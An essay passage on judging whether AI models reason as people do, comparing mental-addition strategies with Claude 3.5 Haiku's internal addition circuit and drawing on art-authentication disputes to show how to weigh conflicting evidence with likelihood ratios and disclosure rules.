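In the study of mathematical anxiety, the researchers distinguished ten common strategies. Participants most often recalled the sum of each column, which they did in 56% of trials. Participants in *Give or Take* said they had recalled the answer for 63% of additions, counted for 24% and transformed the problem into an easier one for 10%. "Recalled" is ambiguous, because someone who remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 and then adds the tens may also say they recalled the answer.

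Even adults sometimes solve a small sum by first making ten. *Decade effects in mental addition* gives the example of 6 + 7, which people may solve as 6 + 4 and then 10 + 3. People can also estimate. In *Age-Related Differences of Individuals’ Arithmetic Strategy Utilization*, participants approximated 32 + 56 as 30 + 50 or 40 + 60. But the researchers had taught them these two strategies and asked only for an estimate, so the study doesn't show that people estimate when they need an exact answer.

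Psychologists also disagree about steps as small as adding two digits. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the view that adults may solve sums of small digits by counting so quickly and automatically that it feels like remembering. Others think adults simply remember the answers. People's own reports are unlikely to settle this, because the process is too fast for them to observe.

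### Unlike the school method, or unlike any human method

The table shows four ways of getting from 36 and 59 to 95.

| Method | Steps | Separate carry? |
|---|---|---|
| School columns | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Yes |
| Rounding and correcting | 36 + 60 = 96, then 96 − 1 = 95 | No |
| Splitting to reach a ten | 59 + 1 = 60, then 60 + 35 = 95 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 92, and it ends in 5 | No |

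Claude's method is not the one taught in school, but each of its parts has a human counterpart, since people also remember that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and can estimate the size of a sum. A person could combine the two as Claude does, for example to choose between 85, 95 and 105 on a multiple-choice test.

Claude is unusual in doing both at once and combining them to get an exact answer, apparently as a matter of routine. The human studies provide no good evidence that people usually do this, but they don't rule it out. Someone who works through the columns may also have a rough sense of the total, and notice that something is wrong if they get 815. They would probably not mention this when asked for their strategy. So the evidence shows that the model's method differs from the one it described, but not that it differs from every human method.

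Errors could provide a better comparison. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, which is ten too low. A model whose estimate is too low might also answer 85, so this mistake would not distinguish them. But if the estimate is too high, the model might answer 105, which nobody gets by forgetting a carry. The model might also be off by ten on 31 + 54, which has no carry. Models seldom get such easy sums wrong, so evaluators would have to use longer numbers or disturb the estimate by suppressing some of its features.

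Wen and colleagues' account of Qwen3-4B suggests a different test. In a two-digit sum, the carry potential for the tens digit is the total of the units divided by ten, which is 1.1 for 24 + 37 and 1.6 for 17 + 39. Since 1.1 is closer to a whole number, a model that estimates the carry with some error should go wrong more often on 24 + 37, the sum that people find easier. The human and model results therefore predict opposite patterns of difficulty, although both involve a carry that is partly a matter of degree and so might seem to share a mechanism. Wen and colleagues studied much longer sums, so researchers would have to check that their account applies to short ones.

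Evaluators could also look for a counterpart to the extra time that people need, such as the answer becoming readable later in a transformer's fixed series of layers. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that in the 44-layer model GPT-NeoX-20B, the answer to sums up to 99 settled as the top-ranked prediction around layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it emerged only around layers 35 to 40. This result alone is weak evidence of a human-like process, because larger sums are harder for almost any method. Comparing sums of similar size with and without a carry would be more informative. If the answer appeared equally late for both, the model would lack the extra step that seems to slow people down.

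### When a model's activity resembles a brain's

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with recordings of people's brains. They give the model and the people the same task or text, fit a statistical mapping that predicts the recordings from the model's activations, and test it on recordings they held back. Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur and reported that fine-tuning it on people's choices made its internal activity match brain activity more closely, although they had not trained it on any brain data.

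This makes it more likely that Centaur resembles people in more than its outputs. But it doesn't show that they share an algorithm, because two systems that use different algorithms on the same task still need much of the same information. Suppose one person adds 36 and 59 in columns and another rounds 59 to 60. Both have to represent 36 and 59 at the start and 95 at the end. A statistical model that found these numbers in both brains would make quite good predictions, even though the two people had used different methods.

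When someone chooses between two slot machines, their brain has to register which one they chose last and whether it paid. A network trained to predict their next choice is likely to represent the same facts, because they help it predict. Finding these facts in both the brain and the network therefore doesn't show that the two follow the same steps. To show that, researchers would need to find an intermediate state that one method requires and its rivals do not, such as the carried 1 in column addition, and show that it affects the answer.

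*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows that overall similarity can be misleading. It compared language models with one another on 800 reasoning problems, using a score that is 1 when two networks arrange the problems in the same way internally and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. Pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem averaged 0.95, while pairs that gave the same answer averaged 0.91. The score was 0.88 in the earlier layers, before a model's activity indicated whether it would be right, but only 0.27 in the later layers. The models seemed to represent the problems in similar ways and then process them differently.

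Untrained networks with random weights were more similar to one another (0.86) than trained networks were (0.61). So a high similarity score may come from the design of the networks and the structure of the input. When researchers compare a model with a brain, they need to know how an untrained network of the same design would score.

Mathematics was an exception to part of this pattern, because models were more alike on problems that most of them solved, whereas on other kinds of problem they were more alike when most of them failed. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics problems have fewer correct methods, so models that succeed are more likely to share one. They proposed this after seeing the results, and the different ways of adding 36 and 59 suggest that even simple arithmetic can be done by many methods.

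Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use information they share. A classifier trained on one model's activity could predict whether a second model would answer correctly 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the information the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. This is a weak example of the difference between finding information in a network and showing that the network uses it, because the classifier had not found much to remove.

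### What the tools miss

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic says that understanding a single trace takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. We therefore know most about how models handle short prompts with a simple structure, which may not be typical of how they reason about harder problems.

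The traces are also incomplete on the prompts where they work. The network of 30 million features reproduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity with an average error of about 22%, and the diagrams show the missing part as unexplained inputs. The traces don't show why a model attends to particular parts of the prompt either. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The diagram traces the answer B back to the letter itself and to a feature for text that follows "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

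Some of what the diagrams show may come from the tools. The second network might reproduce the original's activity in a different way, and the researchers choose how to name and group the features. They first thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding 6 and 9. They could correct this by checking the feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there is no such complete list for features that represent a disease or a state.

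Interventions only partly guard against these errors. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. Their diagrams predicted the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later, but much less well after many layers. This is enough to support a claim such as "the model used Texas as a step", but not a claim that the diagram lists every step or that the model lacks a human-like step nobody found.

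Researchers can't intervene on human thought in a comparable way, such as by replacing "Texas" with "California" in someone's head to see whether the person says "Sacramento". They have response times, errors, self-reports and brain recordings, which suggest the main steps of mental addition but not the circuit that carries them out. When evaluators compare a detailed diagram of a model with a short description of a human strategy, part of the difference comes from the amount of detail. For example, "Claude rotates points on circles while people add digits" compares two levels of description, because a person's neurons may also do something that looks nothing like adding digits. A fair comparison would describe both at the level of steps such as estimating the size of the answer, recalling 6 + 9 and carrying.

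The experts who examined Van Meegeren's forgeries had more to compare their findings with than researchers examining a network do. When the Coremans committee X-rayed the suspected faces, it could compare them with faces in accepted Vermeers. Keisch and colleagues could measure lead from many sources and knew how fast it decays. They didn't need to know how Vermeer painted, because he could not have used lead smelted in the twentieth century. Nothing found in a network so far rules out a shared procedure in that way. An internal trace is more like the X-rayed faces, where a difference counts only if it is larger than the differences among genuine examples. For mental addition, the genuine examples include people who work in columns, round, split numbers at the ten, count, or remember the answer, and psychologists still disagree about which of these methods some people use.

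## Combining evidence that disagrees

An evaluator may find that a model makes human-like mistakes and has an internal step that resembles a person's, but fails a behavioural probe. Experts who authenticate paintings often have to judge from similarly mixed evidence. The Art Newspaper compares authentication to a three-legged stool of connoisseurship, technical analysis and provenance, but the three don't always support the same attribution.

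### Five opinions about one panel

The Museum of Fine Arts in Budapest owns a *Virgin and Child in an Archway* that the Flemish artist Petrus Christus painted in the early 1450s. Two other versions exist, and experts disagreed for decades about their age. *17th-century copies of a 15th-century early Netherlandish painting* (Verheyen, Harteveld et al., 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. The table shows what that evidence suggested about the version that belongs to the Dutch state.

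| Evidence | Suggested date |
|---|---|
| Exhibition label (1952) | Twentieth century, a forgery |
| Pigments (1967) | Before 1750 |
| Tree rings in the panel (1994) | Fifteenth century |
| Style (1995) | Seventeenth century |
| Ownership records | Late nineteenth century or earlier |

Verheyen and colleagues photographed the tree rings, measured them again and compared them with dated wood. The outermost ring grew in 1632, so nobody could have painted on this panel in the fifteenth century. They found a similar date for the other version, and radiocarbon dating supported that date. The radiocarbon dating still relied on a count of the rings, but not on matching their pattern to dated wood.

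The experts settled the question by checking which dates each piece of evidence ruled out, not by counting opinions. The ownership records ruled out a twentieth-century forgery. The pigments couldn't separate the fifteenth century from the seventeenth, because painters used them in both, but the new tree-ring date ruled out the fifteenth. That left the seventeenth century, the date given by the art historians who had judged by style.

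However, the 1994 result also came from tree rings, and it was wrong by two centuries because of several measurement errors. Someone who always trusted laboratory results over judgments made by eye would have rejected the correct date.

### Why one bad result can outweigh many good ones

Sloggett explains in *Unmasking Art Forgery* why tests on materials are better at refuting an attribution than confirming it. If an artist used lead white and bone black, finding both in a picture proves little, because thousands of other pictures contain them. But if the picture contains titanium white and the artist died before anyone made that pigment, this result alone may be enough to reject the attribution.

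Likelihood ratios show how much more a failed test can matter than a passed one. Suppose every genuine work would pass a pigment test and 95% of other pictures from the period would too. A pass then has a ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Passing ten such tests would multiply the odds that a picture is genuine by only 1.7, and by less in practice, since a painter who used one period pigment probably used the others. A result that a genuine work could not produce has a ratio of zero, which reduces the odds to zero however many tests the picture has passed.

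Few results are that decisive. Sloggett points out that titanium white may come from a restorer. Verheyen and colleagues found signs of modern pigments in both copies, but only in small retouched areas, so this didn't show that the rest of the paint was modern. They also found no carbon underdrawing on one copy, although fifteenth-century painters normally made one. This counts somewhat against an early date, but thick paint can hide a drawing from the infrared camera.

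Owners sometimes misunderstand the asymmetry. Kallir, an expert on Egon Schiele, describes receiving fakes with long scientific reports supporting them. The reports show only that Schiele could have used the materials.

### The Bath of Diana

Peter Paul Rubens painted *The Bath of Diana* in about 1635, and the original is missing. Experts long considered a version in a private French collection to be a copy. In March 2025 Art Recognition, the company in the Van Eyck dispute, presented an analysis that divided this version into 29 patches. *Did AI just authenticate a version of one of Rubens’s most famous works?* (Harris, 2025) gives the results.

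| Probability that Rubens painted the patch | Number of patches | Company's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 10 | Clearly authentic |
| 60–80% | 8 | Authentic |
| 50–60% | 7 | Inconclusive |
| Below 50% | 4 | Not authentic |

The figure of Diana was among the parts with a negative result. Carina Popovici, the company's chief executive, concluded that Rubens had painted some of the picture and that his workshop might have painted the rest.

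Nils Büttner disagreed. He chairs the Centrum Rubenianum, the leading authority on Rubens attributions. He told Harris that the software was good but that its results conflicted with the views of Rubens scholars, and that a condition report showed the picture was "not the real thing". As quoted, he didn't say which findings in the report he meant, so readers can't tell whether they were anachronistic or just unusual.

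Like the fragments in the Van Eyck dispute, the 18 positive patches come from one photograph of one picture, so the system could be wrong about all of them for the same reason. Treating them as independent could therefore overstate the evidence for Rubens. If each patch doubled the odds in his favour, 18 independent patches would multiply the odds by 262,144.

The mixture of scores is also hard to interpret, because it might come from Rubens working with an assistant or from a skilled copyist who imitated some passages better than others. The company trained its system on copies as well as accepted works. To separate these explanations, it would need to publish patch-by-patch scores for other copies and for pictures that Rubens is known to have painted with assistants. If copies often get 18 positive patches, the result is weak evidence that Rubens worked on the painting.

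Rubens and his assistants used the same ready-primed panels and the same paint, as Büttner explained in CODART's *On AI and Connoisseurship* (2023). Material tests can therefore show that a picture came from another period, but they seldom show who in the studio painted it.

The primer, or ground, is one feature that may be unusual without being impossible. Büttner wrote that Rubens's canvases have an opaque grey layer under the picture. But red in a sample from a disputed canvas could be quite normal, because Rubens's own *Peace and War* has a thick reddish-brown layer beneath a very thin grey-brown one, according to RKD Studies' *Minerva protects Pax from Mars ('Peace and War')*.

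A red layer directly under the paint would be more surprising. RKD Studies' *Case Study for Using the DttG database* counts 193 paintings with red as the lower of two grounds, out of 834 in a database of mostly Netherlandish pictures, but only 33 (about 4%) with red on top. That rarity would count against Rubens if his own practice was similar, but would not rule him out.

Judgements of quality can change without any change in the picture. Popovici pointed to a fragment of another *Bath of Diana* in Rotterdam, which the Rubenianum accepted as by Rubens in the 1990s but doubted in a 2016 publication. The museum's website still attributes it to him. Such changes are a reason to give judgements of quality less weight than a reliable date, but not to ignore them, since connoisseurs were right about the Christus copies.

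Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. The scores do not establish that Rubens worked on the French picture, and Büttner's quoted objections do not rule it out. If the result for Diana is reliable, Rubens did not paint the whole picture himself, but he could still have painted it with his workshop.

### What a mismatch rules out

Evidence can also contradict only part of a claim about shared reasoning. If a model's processing does not slow down when a sum requires a carry, this is evidence that its basic operations differ from a person's, but it might still go through the same steps. The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 counts against the claim that it uses the school method, but its answers still match ours, and it may share smaller steps, such as recalling that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

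A mismatch at one level refutes the claim that the model and humans match at that level, along with any other claim that requires such a match. For example, a proven difference in algorithm or architecture rules out Pylyshyn's strong equivalence but not weak equivalence.

This allows an evaluator to cheat, perhaps without noticing. After each failure, they can switch to a less detailed claim and report that it passed. To prevent this, they should decide before testing which results would make them abandon each claim. They also need to check whether a failure was caused by something other than the reasoning being tested, such as a model getting a base-8 sum wrong only because it misread the notation.

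Failing to find a human-like step inside a model is weaker evidence against shared reasoning than finding a different step that produces the same result, because current tools miss much of what a network computes. If researchers find no carrying step in a model that adds numbers, they should lower the odds that it adds column by column, but not to zero.

### A worked verdict

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model adds three-digit numbers in columns, carrying from right to left. The model and all figures below are invented for illustration. The evaluator initially puts the odds that the model uses this method at 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and then obtains three results.

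| Result | Probability if it adds in columns | Probability if it uses another method | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue: its wrong answers are often ten too low | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Behavioural probe: it adds correctly under a new rule for carrying | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Internal finding: altering a carry-like feature changes the next digit as predicted | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |

The surface cue has a ratio close to 1 because a model trained on human text could have picked up the mistake without the method. If the results are independent under each hypothesis, the evaluator can multiply the ratios:

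1/4 × 1.2 × 4 × 6 = 7.2.

Odds of 7.2 to 1 correspond to a chance of 88%.

But suppose the researchers found the carry-like feature by searching for activity that predicted the model's correct answers on the probe. Any model that passes the probe is then more likely to yield such a feature, however it adds. Imagine 100 models that don't add in columns, of which twenty pass the probe and ten yield the feature. If the two results were unrelated, about two models would show both, but in this example the search method raises that number to eight.

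Among the 20 that pass, the internal finding now appears in 8, or 40%, instead of 10%. If it still appears in 60% of the column-adders that pass, its ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the calculation becomes

1/4 × 1.2 × 4 × 1.5 = 1.8.

The chance is now 64%. An evaluator who had decided to accept the claim at 80% or higher would accept it in the first case but not in the second, even though the three results look the same in both cases.

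We can use the same figures when the evidence disagrees, for example when the model passes the probe but altering the supposed carry feature does not change the next digit.

| Internal test | Chance of column addition if independent | Chance if the internal test depends on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | 55% | 55% |
| Predicted effect found | 88% | 64% |
| Predicted effect not found | 35% | 44% |

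If the internal test and the probe are dependent, the internal test adds less to what the probe has already shown, whether its result is favourable or unfavourable. The starting odds matter too. An evaluator who began with a 5% chance that the model shares human reasoning would reach 60% after three independent favourable results, but only 27% if the results were dependent. Publishing the likelihood ratios with a range of starting odds is therefore more honest than publishing a single percentage.

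Dependence between sources of evidence can be easy to overlook. Art Recognition's *Anthony van Dyck’s Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán* reports that the company's system gave a disputed portrait a 79% probability of not being authentic. Büttner had also decided that Van Dyck did not paint it. The company calls the two conclusions independent, but Büttner had approved the paintings in the training set. He and the system could still have disagreed, so their agreement is some evidence, but they would share any mistake in his idea of a genuine Van Dyck.

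Such connections are hard to track by hand once there are more than a few results. A Bayesian network is a diagram of probabilities that records how each piece of evidence depends on the others. NICAS, a Dutch research network, describes a project begun in 2016 to apply Bayesian networks to paintings. An evaluator could draw a Bayesian network for a model, but would still have to justify the probabilities.

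### Four grades of match

Even a well-calculated percentage applies to only one question, such as whether the model adds in columns. Someone who wants to use the model may not need to know that much. A verdict in four grades relates the evidence to how they intend to use the model.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Use it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on tested items | Close agreement on a random sample of the questions that matter | Replacing some survey participants for questions of that kind |
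| Same outputs under alteration | Agreement on new tasks where rival processes predict different answers | Predicting people's answers in new settings with similar changes |
| Same course of behaviour | Agreement on process features and tasks that the developer did not train on | Simulating how people search, learn or give up during a task |
| Same intermediate steps | Interventions on the model, with separate evidence that people take those steps | Helping to explain human thought at the level of those steps |

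A model that replaces survey participants needs regular checks against new human answers, because people's opinions change and the model may not change with them. It also needs separate checks for each group, since an average can hide large errors about a minority. A model that predicts choices well in a new game may still predict poorly how long people keep playing.

A model can meet a higher grade without meeting every grade below it. For example, it could match a child's intermediate steps by carrying digits the same way, but fail to match the course of behaviour because it shows none of the child's hesitation. Evaluators should therefore report a separate result for each grade, including "not tested". They should also name the task, because a match on slot machine tasks is weak evidence of a match on syllogisms.

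The last grade requires the most evidence from psychology. An intervention showing that a model uses a carry explains how the model adds, but it helps explain how people add only if response times, errors or other human evidence suggest that they carry too.

### What a report should disclose

*Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes disclosure rules for software that assesses paintings. Under these rules, developers would publish the number of genuine and false examples in the training data, describe any gaps in it and name the experts who helped choose it. They would also record the system's version, explain what its probabilities mean and show how it responds to changes in lighting or image resolution. Art Recognition co-wrote the framework, so it has an interest in rules it can meet, but these details would have made its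 analysis of *The Bath of Diana* much easier to assess.

A report on whether a model reasons as people do should disclose similar things:

- The exact claim, its level of description and the rival processes, with a dated record of what each one predicted.
- The model's version, settings and instructions, what the evaluator knows about its training, and who supplied that information.
- The number of human participants, how the researchers recruited and supervised them, what instructions they received, and how far they agreed with one another.
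- Every test the evaluator ran, including failures and abandoned tests, with answers to individual items as well as averages.
- For internal findings, the share of prompts that the researchers could explain, the size of each intervention and the effects they did not predict.
- The starting odds and likelihood ratios, with the reasons for them, and any results that share data, methods or staff.
- The grade of match for each task, and the uses that the evidence does not support.
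- Who paid for the work, who chose the test items and whether the developer saw them beforehand.

New test items have to stay private while they are in use, but the evaluator can leave a dated copy of the items and predictions with an independent group and publish both afterwards. Outsiders could then check that the evaluator had not changed either after seeing the results.
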